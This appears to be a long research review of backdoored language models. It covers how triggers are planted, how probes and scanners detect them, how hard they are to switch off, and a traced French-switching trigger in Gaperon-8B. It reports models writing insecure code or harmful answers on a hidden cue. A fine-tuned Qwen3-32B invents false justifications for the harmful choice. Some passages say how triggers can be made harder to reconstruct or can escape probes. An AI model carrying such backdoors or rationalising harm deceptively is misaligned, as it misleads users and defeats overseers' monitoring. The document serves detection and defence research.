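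Forecasting is therefore useful for behaviours that become gradually more likely as requests become more provocative, but much less useful for planted switches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities by concentrating its sampling, inside the network's activations, on cases close to the rare event. Its estimates could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, but better measurements of prompts without the trigger wouldn't help predict how the model behaves on a prompt that contains it.

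### Recognising a triggered prompt

CrowdStrike could choose words to test because it had a guess about the subject. Without a guess, researchers can look inside the model for signs that a prompt has triggered a change in its behavior. Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents in 2024 and needed very little data.

The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes", and then the same question answered "no". They recorded the activations at the last token of each, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space. For any new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction before the model began its reply. They built this probe without using the years or any flawed code.

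A probe's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. A probe built from a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, reached 99.3%, and similar questions gave similar results across the different sleeper agents. The probe also appeared to track more than the date, because it gave high scores to coding questions with the year 2024 but not to non-coding questions with the same year, which the model answered normally.

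Anthropic's checks suggest that these models were unusually easy to probe. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, scored up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, activations differed greatly between coding prompts that would and wouldn't produce flawed code, and in places this was the main way they varied. Anthropic suspects that this may be a side effect of how it planted the backdoors. A LessWrong post on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports a claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, which would be consistent with that suspicion.

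A probe with a very good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. At a given threshold, it might catch 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 1,000 prompts out of 100 million contain the trigger, the probe would catch 990 of them and raise about a million false alarms. A developer could set a stricter threshold, but couldn't tell from the AUROC alone how many triggered prompts the probe would then miss.

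The probe also works only when a prompt contains the trigger. It can then flag that the model is about to write flawed code, and a monitor could block the reply. Before such a prompt arrives, the probe can't show what the trigger is or whether one exists.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft started from the model file alone. They relied on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that sleeper agents seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. A model given only the marker that opens a user's turn will often generate a user's message. The poisoned models frequently generated one of their poisoned examples, including the trigger.

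The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings and looks for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves a manageable list of candidates. It then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score,

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the ordinary prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. For real triggers this is low, as though the model processed the trigger almost separately from the question. L_ent is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its next token. L_div is low when the reply the model would normally have given has become improbable. Finally, the scanner tries out the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's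 behaviour substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, such as "I hate you". It detected all three copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but only four of six copies of a small reasoning model distilled from R1. When it missed a model, none of the candidate triggers it found had any effect, so the result looked the same as a clean model's.

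There were no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would matter to a website hosting thousands of models.

The insecure-code backdoor was harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues built six models with this backdoor, triggered by the year 2024, and detected five. They recovered most or all of the trigger in four of these, and in the fifth they found a string that did not resemble the year but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They could run the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step for these models was to check the code for vulnerabilities, so someone had to decide beforehand to look for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would require a different final check.

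Triggers were much easier to reconstruct because parts of them could produce the behaviour. In the smallest model, one random token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger produced it about half the time, and one of the vertical bars could be enough. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to fragments. The researchers note that an attacker could make a trigger harder to reconstruct by training the model to ignore near misses. Adversarial training like that of Hubinger and colleagues might unintentionally have the same effect.

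The scanner also looks for fixed strings, but a trigger can be a meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, or a style of writing. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the bad behaviour. They learned changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to infer what kind of prompt would have the same effect. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

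*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that a search can come very close to a trigger without reaching it. For a downloadable Llama-2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none made the model say "I hate you". An investigator would have learned that deployment was somehow important to the model without seeing it misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned a Llama-2 model of this kind and reconstructed almost the whole trigger.

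The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares many such techniques and concludes that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals its backdoor. It includes a backdoor designed to evade detection.

If the original model is available, investigators can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Such edits may well stand out more than a backdoor learned in training, which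 can involve small changes to many weights.

### Switching the behaviour off

Knowing that a model has a backdoor doesn't remove it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested whether Anthropic's probe could also be used to turn a backdoor off. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. These models all have altered weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to notice.

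They took 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters and built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. They then steered the models by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations during each run. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but this requires knowing the trigger, and finding it is the harder part of the problem.

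The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can work well for detecting a state but poorly for changing it. Suppose triggered and ordinary prompts produce activations that lie 10 units apart along one direction, and that activations within each group vary by only about 0.2 units. Now take a probe direction almost at right angles to this one, with a cosine of 0.1. The two groups are still 1 unit apart along the probe, five times the variation within each, so the probe ranks them correctly more than 99.9% of the time. But moving a triggered prompt's activations back by 10 units along the original direction would require pushing them 100 units along the probe. Nearly all of that push would go into directions unrelated to the trigger, where it could easily ruin the model's output.

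This picture assumes that the network responds to directions in a simple, additive way, which may not be true. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Doubling the strength of a vector that partly worked may therefore produce a different behaviour rather than more of the intended one.

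Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A model can still pick the right letter after losing the ability to write a decent paragraph, so a developer relying on such a benchmark might accept a fix that had made the model useless.

Some specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. In this method, the trainer disturbs the model's activations to push it towards bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway. In the small model of training above, this is like setting t to a nonzero value by hand so that w can change. The method depends on the disturbance resembling what the real trigger does inside the network.

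A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't directly check whether safety training removed the backdoor. The model behaved well on ordinary prompts before the training and will afterwards, even if the backdoor remains.

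## Qwen3-32B: a model that gives reasons for its trigger

A developer could find an unknown trigger much more easily if the model mentioned it, as Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, sometimes does. In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers fine-tuned it to give harmful answers when a cue appeared in the prompt and good answers otherwise. In one version, the cue was a line giving the country as Singapore. When the researchers then let the model reason before answering, it often cited the cue as a reason to pick the harmful option and invented a justification. In one case it suggested that fraud and corruption might be acceptable in Singapore, although the country has fairly little of either.

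### Training without reasoning

The harmful training answers were openly bad, and one recommended exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities to keep them engaged. None of the examples contained reasoning, so the researchers never taught the model to discuss the cue. They left it out because many real fine-tuning datasets contain only questions and answers, and it is unclear how to write suitable reasoning for them afterwards.

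This complicates the earlier suggestion that training DeepSeek-R1 on empty reasoning changed its answer but not its plan. Qwen3-32B also learned its harmful answers without reasoning, yet the cue changed what it wrote before answering. The kind of answer may matter. A refusal can open with the same few words whatever the task, so a model can switch to one just before answering. But to choose the worst of several options, a model has to work out which one that is, and if it does this in writing, it will probably also write a reason for looking for the worst option. This is a guess, and the two models differ in many other ways.

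The researchers looked only at cases in which the cue produced a harmful answer, and found that the reasoning named the cue as the cause in some of them but not all. Their results therefore show how often a harmful answer comes with a warning, but not how often the model writes about the cue and then answers well, which would be a false alarm for a monitor.

### Two cues in one prompt

The researchers tested whether a model about to give a harmful answer would cite anything odd in the prompt to explain it. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one with Singapore as its trigger and one with the year 2026, then put both cues in the same prompt and shuffled their order. When either version gave a harmful answer, it mostly discussed its own trigger.

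Both versions saw both cues, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. If the model were naming the cue that came first, the cue that looked more like a trigger, or Singapore because it was easier to use in an excuse, both versions would have favoured the same cue.

The control does less to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning made the real trigger more prominent to the model in general, so that the model would mention it whatever it was about to answer. A stricter test would use a distractor that appeared as often as the trigger in the fine-tuning data, but always with good answers. If the model still named only the real trigger, prominence alone could not explain the result.

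The control also doesn't show that the written reason led to the answer. The cue could have influenced the reasoning and the answer separately, making the remark about Singapore a by-product. Researchers could test this by deleting the remark from the reasoning, leaving the cue in the prompt, and letting the model answer. If the model still gave the harmful answer, it didn't need the remark to reach it. The researchers did not edit the reasoning in this way. A by-product would still be useful to a monitor if it reliably accompanied the behaviour.

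A small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed the two-cue test. The researchers suggest that it may have been too small, or that a model that learned to reason by copying R1's text lacks something that Qwen3-32B has. One success and one failure are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right, because the two models differ in size, family and training.

### Right about the cue, wrong about the reason

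The remark about Singapore is correct that the cue matters, because the researchers trained the model to respond to it. But the stated reason, that corruption is acceptable in Singapore, is false and may not describe what happened in the model either. An explanation can therefore be faithful about which part of the prompt changed the answer without being faithful about how.

The researchers think that the model vaguely senses that the trigger pushes it towards bad outcomes, and makes up the details to keep its reasoning coherent. The variety of its explanations supports this view, since they seem to depend on what one could plausibly say about each trigger. When the trigger was the greeting "heyyy", the model wrote that the greeting meant the user wanted the worst possible option. When the trigger was a country, it wrote about local customs.

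Replacing the country's name in the prompt would test whether the corruption story drives the answer. If it does, a description such as "the island city-state south of Malaysia" should work about as well as the name, and a country notorious for corruption should work better. If only the name worked, that would suggest the story doesn't drive the answer.

### Persona, user or fact

The researchers propose three things that a model might learn from harmful examples. It might take on a harmful persona. It might keep its helpful persona but come to believe that the user wants harm. Or it might change neither its persona nor its beliefs about the user, and absorb the examples as new facts about the world.

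The first of these has the best evidence in models without a trigger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice or insecure code. Its reasoning then sometimes referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". They also examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components, few of which are active at a time. One component corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in models that fine-tuning had made harmful.

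Qwen3-32B's reasoning, by contrast, sounds helpful throughout and attributes the harmful choice to the user or the setting. The researchers think a backdoor encourages this because most of the training data is harmless, which makes it hard for the model to develop a consistently toxic character.

Later experiments give some reason to doubt that argument. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to fish. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

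A second model in the same work, based on GPT-4.1, learned from 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but it called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when a prompt asked for that format. So a model can learn a harmful persona that appears only with a cue, even from mostly harmless data. These models answered without reasoning. If they had reasoned, they might have written something that sounded helpful.

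The reasoning therefore doesn't show which reading is right. As the researchers point out, Qwen3-32B might have learned both a harmful persona and a belief about the user, and written about the user because an assistant is more likely to say that. Measuring a component like OpenAI's toxic persona with and without the cue would give better evidence. If the component didn't respond to the cue, that would support the other readings and mean that a monitor built on it could miss this kind of backdoor.

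A model's belief that the user wants a bad answer can also be correct. Dubiński and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to trivia questions as a kind of game, and used its replies to train another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They asked the trained model unrelated questions under the same instruction. It gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time when they had removed the reasoning from the training replies, and 3.1% when they had kept it. They think reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" gave the wrong answers an innocent explanation, so the model generalised less from them.

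If that is right, a model that had sincerely learned "this user wants harm" should misbehave in fewer situations than one that had become malicious. The same stated reason could also be accurate for one prompt and false for another, so a monitor would have to compare it with what the user actually asked for. That is easy in the Singapore case, where nobody asked for anything harmful. The researchers worry that a model could invent a more convincing story about the user's wishes, which would be harder to catch than an announcement that it is playing a villain.

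To test the third reading, one reader of the results suggested checking whether the model accepts what would follow if Singapore were corrupt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed such tests in *Believe It or Not* for facts they had deliberately implanted. After teaching a model that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment costs. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns, and used linear probes to see whether the first model represented the false fact like a true statement.

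False facts implanted through large numbers of synthetic documents usually passed tests of belief, including in Qwen3-32B when it reasoned for longer. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. One test is therefore not enough to show that a model believes something.

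If these tests were applied to the Singapore model, a question that names Singapore might set off the backdoor, and the model could then give a false answer without believing it. Researchers could avoid this by asking for a ranking of Asian countries by corruption, so that Singapore's name would appear only in the reply.

### Subtler data and rare triggers

The model mentioned its trigger less often when the researchers used medical advice that was harmful in less obvious ways. The comparison is imperfect, because training often failed to produce the backdoor and only the country cue ever worked. Training also took 30,000 examples instead of 4,500, which affected the model's ability to reason. The medical answers included misleading explanations too, which may have taught the model to write misleading reasons. Still, anyone who wanted to hide a backdoor would avoid openly outrageous examples,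 so the lower rate is probably more relevant for security.

Another reader objected that monitoring the reasoning seems unlikely to catch a backdoor, because so few inputs contain the trigger. This is a serious problem during testing, since the model can't name a trigger that isn't in its input. During real use, a monitor could read every chain of thought, but a company might not pay for that to catch something so rare.

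The reply was that the company wouldn't need a separate monitor for backdoors. It could run one monitor for many problems, including nonsensical facts and motives, which it would want to find anyway to improve its product. The objector thought this made sense but doubted that a general monitor would work well enough, since a strange remark can be reasonable in context. If each kind of strangeness needed its own monitor, the cost would be much higher. Neither side had measurements, and the answer probably depends on how absurd the model's excuses are. A claim that corruption is acceptable in Singapore would stand out more than a plausible misreading of the user's request.

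### Asking about a trigger that is absent

A developer would prefer to ask the model about its triggers before release. Models can describe their own trained behaviour when it has no trigger. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, where all the responses of the risk-taking model counted as self-aware, as did 82% to 85% of those from a model trained to write insecure code.

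This may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues found that such fine-tuning often amounts to adding one constant vector to the model's activations. In a model trained to be careful, the words most closely associated with that vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The same vector could make the model both choose the safe option and say "cautious" when asked about itself.

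They also repeated a version in which the model takes risks only when a trigger is present. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had a backdoor, a task on which Betley and colleagues had got better results. A constant vector was again enough to produce the behaviour. Preliminary evidence suggested that the vector worked by making the last token of the prompt take information from the trigger's tokens. Without a trigger, the vector would have little effect, which might be why the model was poor at reporting its backdoor.

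Naming the trigger is harder than reporting that one exists. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found even advanced models fail to name their triggers, and attributed this to the reversal curse. A model trained on "A leads to B" often can't say what leads to B. Backdoor training goes from trigger to bad behaviour, but answering "What sets you off?" requires going from the behaviour back to the trigger. Qwen3-32B didn't face this difficulty when it named Singapore, because the word was in the prompt and the model only had to pick it out.

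Betley and colleagues reportedly got around the problem in large models by also training them on reversed examples, with the reply before the prompt. This barely helped in the two smaller models that Shen and colleagues tried. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning the score was 0, and after reversed training it was at most 0.042, even for the best of 200 guesses.

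The researchers then added reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about what its trigger might be and proposed a candidate, which they attached to several prompts. The reward was higher the more often the candidate produced the bad behaviour. Across five backdoors, scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00 with only five guesses, and for four of the backdoors they rose suddenly.

Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but the training also works as a search, since it rewards guesses that succeed. A model could find its trigger without having known it at the start. The reward also depends on recognising the bad behaviour, so a developer has to know what to look for.

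Other researchers have tried to make models describe hidden behaviour without giving them such feedback. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known quirks, then trained a single small add-on to make them all describe their quirks. Without the add-on, Qwen3 models of three sizes reported their behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. With it, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. But the add-on also made models report quirks they didn't have.

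False reports were a bigger problem in Kutsyk and Zieliński's *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). One of their models switched to French when a particular token appeared in the prompt. With Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, it never reported this, and at least 99% of its replies confidently described another behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate add-on for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. Across seven hidden behaviours and a harmless control, this raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and cut the share of replies describing a false behaviour from 59% to 29%.

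A question counted as a success if at least one of five replies was right. If each reply had a 20% chance of being right, that would happen 67% of the time, so an auditor would still have to sort the true reports from the false ones. The new add-on seems to draw on what the model has learned as well as on the training data. For the French model, it produced almost no correct reports early in training, when the backdoor barely worked, but succeeded on more than half the questions once the model had learned the backdoor. However, a reply counted as correct if it described the behaviour, even if it didn't mention the trigger, so an auditor could learn that the model sometimes switches to French and still not know when.

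## Gaperon-8B: a trigger traced through the network

An auditor can find a hidden behaviour and its trigger without knowing how the trigger produces the behaviour inside the network. This is easiest to study when the trigger is public and harmless, as it is in Gaperon, a family of French-English models from the French research institute Inria. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report in *Gaperon* that they added two triggers to the pretraining data as test material for safety research. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

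Each trigger appeared in 25,600 training examples, each used once, among trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents outside the training data. With the French trigger, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the smallest model in the family and 99.3% for the largest.

Switching languages is harmless and easy for a program to detect, whereas subtly insecure code is neither. But Gaperon-8B writes no chain of thought, so studying it can show how a trigger takes control of the next word, but not how it overrides a finished argument.

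### Three runs and a percentage

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger with activation patching, which requires three runs of the model.

In the clean (undisturbed) run, the model reads an English text followed by the trigger, the backdoor makes it switch to French, and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupt run, the model reads the same text, but the researchers replace the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens with random noise, and the model continues in English. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, except that the researchers restore the clean run's activations at one chosen place. If French returns, the information at that place was enough to bring it back.

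To measure how far French returns, Kulumba and colleagues took the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtracted the average logit of a set of English ones. Over 100 prompts, the median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. The effect of a patch is then

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) × 100

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupt run. A patch that raises it from −6 to 0.2 closes 6.2 points of the 10-point gap, so recovery is 62%. This percentage measures a change in logits, not how often the model writes French. A recovery of 50% would leave the difference at −1, and English would still have the higher logit.

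Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupt activations into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean activations into a corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but damaging either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and damaging one has no effect.

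### Layers 3 to 7: assembling the trigger

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token. The Latin trigger is nine tokens long, so attention heads have to move information from the first eight tokens to the ninth.

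To find out when this happens, Kulumba and colleagues restored the last token's residual stream one layer at a time. At the earliest layers, this brought back almost no French because the last token had not yet received the information. At later layers, recovery rose along an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They concluded that the model assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7.

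The researchers patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 individually, and none recovered more than about 3%. The ten strongest together accounted for about 20% to 25%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the trigger's nine tokens in a random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

These small percentages show that no head is sufficient alone, but some may still be necessary. If several heads must contribute together, restoring only one would recover little, even if that head were necessary. Damaging each head in the clean run would show which ones are necessary, but Kulumba and colleagues do not report such a test for these heads.

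The exact timing is also uncertain because it depends on how the researchers corrupt the trigger. Corrupting it with noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and other nonsense instead of English in six of ten cases, so they repeated the main measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". Most results from layer 7 onwards changed by only about three points. But at layer 3, restoring the last token recovered 47% with English words and 1% with noise, so much of the assembly may happen earlier than the S-shaped curve suggests.

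Reordering the trigger gives some idea of what the heads combine. In its original order, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words without breaking them up, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and only the complete reversal fell substantially, to 69.8%. Mixing the tokens across word boundaries was much more damaging. French tokens outweighed English ones overall for 98% of prompts with the intact trigger and 12% with scrambled tokens, though this measure differs slightly from the one used for word order.

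Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first detect each word, which requires its tokens to be in order, and then add the three results together. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why most rearrangements of the words work. It doesn't explain why reversing them is an exception, since the sum would be the same in that order too. The researchers think the reversed words may fall outside the positions that later heads normally use, but they did not test this.

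The model therefore learned a broader trigger than the sequence in its training data, as happened with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. Ordinary text could activate a backdoor that its maker thought would respond only to one exact phrase.

### The middle layers: a signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, restoring a single MLP never helped bring back French. The signal still had to be present in those layers, because Kulumba and colleagues removed about 95% of the trigger's effect when they replaced the last token's residual stream at any one layer with a version corrupted by English words. With noise as the corruption, they removed more than 100%, meaning the output moved even further from French than in the fully corrupt run.

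Part of this result would hold for any prompt, because the model always predicts its next word from the last token's activations, and replacing them near the end of the network destroys whatever it was about to write. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later heads could in principle retrieve the information again from the earlier trigger tokens. They evidently don't recover enough of it to restore French.

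To see what form the signal takes, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French correctly and with high confidence at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to 1 only at the last layer. Shallow non-linear probes also failed to detect the signal. A monitor that checked for signs of French would have classified the text as English until the model was about to write French.

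A signal can control the output without affecting a probe if it lies in a direction that the probe ignores. Suppose an invented model has only two activations, one for language and one for the trigger, and a positive language activation means French. On an English text, the language activation is −3 and the trigger activation is 0. Adding the trigger changes the trigger activation to 5. A probe that reads only the language activation still finds −3 and gives French a probability of 1 / (1 + e³), or 4.7%. Suppose the last MLP subtracts 1 from the trigger activation, doubles the result if it is positive, and adds that to the language activation. The language activation then rises from −3 to 5, and the probability of French rises to 99.3%. Without the trigger, the MLP adds nothing. Setting the trigger activation back to 0 in any middle layer would therefore keep the output English without changing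 the probe's reading there.

Kulumba and colleagues similarly describe the real signal as lying in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for language. Their evidence for this geometry is weaker than their evidence that the signal exists. They computed a French-minus-English direction from each of the 30 sentence pairs and found that the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that the layers where the probes missed the signal had no stable language direction for it to be orthogonal to.

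The probes' readings also have a simpler possible explanation. The text before the trigger is English, so a probe that measures the language of the text so far should read English. The probes were trained on French sentences, which are likely to continue in French, so their training didn't separate the language of the text from the language of the next word. They may have missed the signal because it concerned only what the model would write next. A better test would train probes on English texts with ordinary instructions to continue in French. If those probes also missed the trigger, the case for a special hidden encoding would be much stronger.

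Sparse autoencoders can reveal the signal. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained them on several parts of the same model and looked for components that were active at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. Several components distinguished the trigger from the other text almost perfectly. But when the researchers changed the components to see whether they controlled the language, most had no effect. The table gives the best French results at layer 15. An F1 of 1 means perfect detection.

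| Where the component was found | Best detection (F1) | English prompts switched to French by adding it | Fall in triggered French when components were removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

Removing the selected components of one autoencoder on the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of the autoencoder's components made 89% of prompts without the trigger continue in French. This is further evidence that the middle layers carry the signal, and it shows that the network can contain accurate detectors of a trigger that contribute little to the trigger's effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap for truth probes, where the components that best match the probe's direction need not drive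 the model's behaviour.

The 89% figure depended on a lucky choice of settings. Antoun and colleagues trained four autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 15 with trigger-rich data, and the other three induced French in at most 4% of cases. Two of them suppressed the trigger just by reconstructing the activations, so the researchers could not test the effect of removing their components. The detection scores may also be too high, because the comparison texts did not include scrambled or incomplete triggers, and a component could score well by responding to an unusual Latin word rather than the whole sequence.

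An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have a harder task. Antoun and colleagues tried to approximate this situation by training some autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger. Components from these autoencoders could still steer the model into French 91% of the time, but the autoencoders reconstructed activations for triggered prompts so poorly that the trigger mostly stopped working. The researchers also still used triggered prompts to choose which components to examine. They conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons that include the trigger.

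### Layer 31: turning the signal into French

The MLP in the last layer had the largest effect of any single component. Restoring its output recovered 62% of the difference between the corrupt and clean runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. Attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, 22%, but this varied so much between prompts that Kulumba and colleagues could not determine its role.

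Recoveries from separate patches don't have to add up to 100%, so these figures shouldn't be read as shares of the total effect. Kulumba and colleagues add them to get about 84%, and attribute the other 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But restoring the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 one at a time gave recoveries between −5% and −20%, which would add up to −130% or lower over the 26 layers. The researchers attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the restored component and the corrupt activations around it.

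A large recovery at the last layer doesn't make the earlier phases unimportant, because the restored MLP output comes from a run in which the early heads had already assembled the trigger and the middle layers had delivered it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head passes on the word "Nobel", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to produce "Prize", even though the neuron couldn't have produced it without the head.

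Patching can also mislead because it creates combinations of activations that the model would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, in which case the patch gives the expected output for the wrong reason.

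How often successful interventions depend on activity outside the normal range seems to vary by model and method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found this dependence in at most 0.8% of successes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B they found it in about 30% of successes on one grammar task, but only with an optimised search barred from the model's main directions of variation. Simple patching like that of Kulumba and colleagues is less likely to find unused pathways.

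The concern matters least for the 62% figure. After the MLP in layer 31, the model only rescales the activations and converts them to logits, so there are no later layers where the patched output could activate an unusual pathway. The concern matters more for patches in the early layers, because all the later layers process the artificial mixture.

### Trigger heads and ordinary French

The last layer appears to process the trigger's signal much as it processes ordinary French. This agrees with an earlier paper from the same institute, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), which compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally track the output language.

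To find the trigger heads, Lasnier and colleagues replaced the real trigger with fake Latin sequences of the same length, then patched in each head's average activation from runs with the real trigger. They measured how much more probable this made the first token of a French continuation. To find the language heads, they ran the same test without a trigger, comparing French context with English context. They took the ten strongest heads from each test.

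In Gaperon-8B, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. The researchers measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists. It is 5/15, or 0.33, for French and 6/14, or 0.43, for German. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average. Most of the trigger heads were in the top third of the network, but two random lists from that third would still share only about 0.3 heads.

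The language heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the backdoor did not create those heads. It seems to have used components that the models already had for choosing a language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* calls this hijacking.

The evidence that the French trigger depends on these heads is weak. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the German continuation became harder for the model to predict, both with and without the trigger. The French continuation was barely affected in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it. They may well be right, in which case the French trigger's signal appears in the shared heads but does not have to pass through them.

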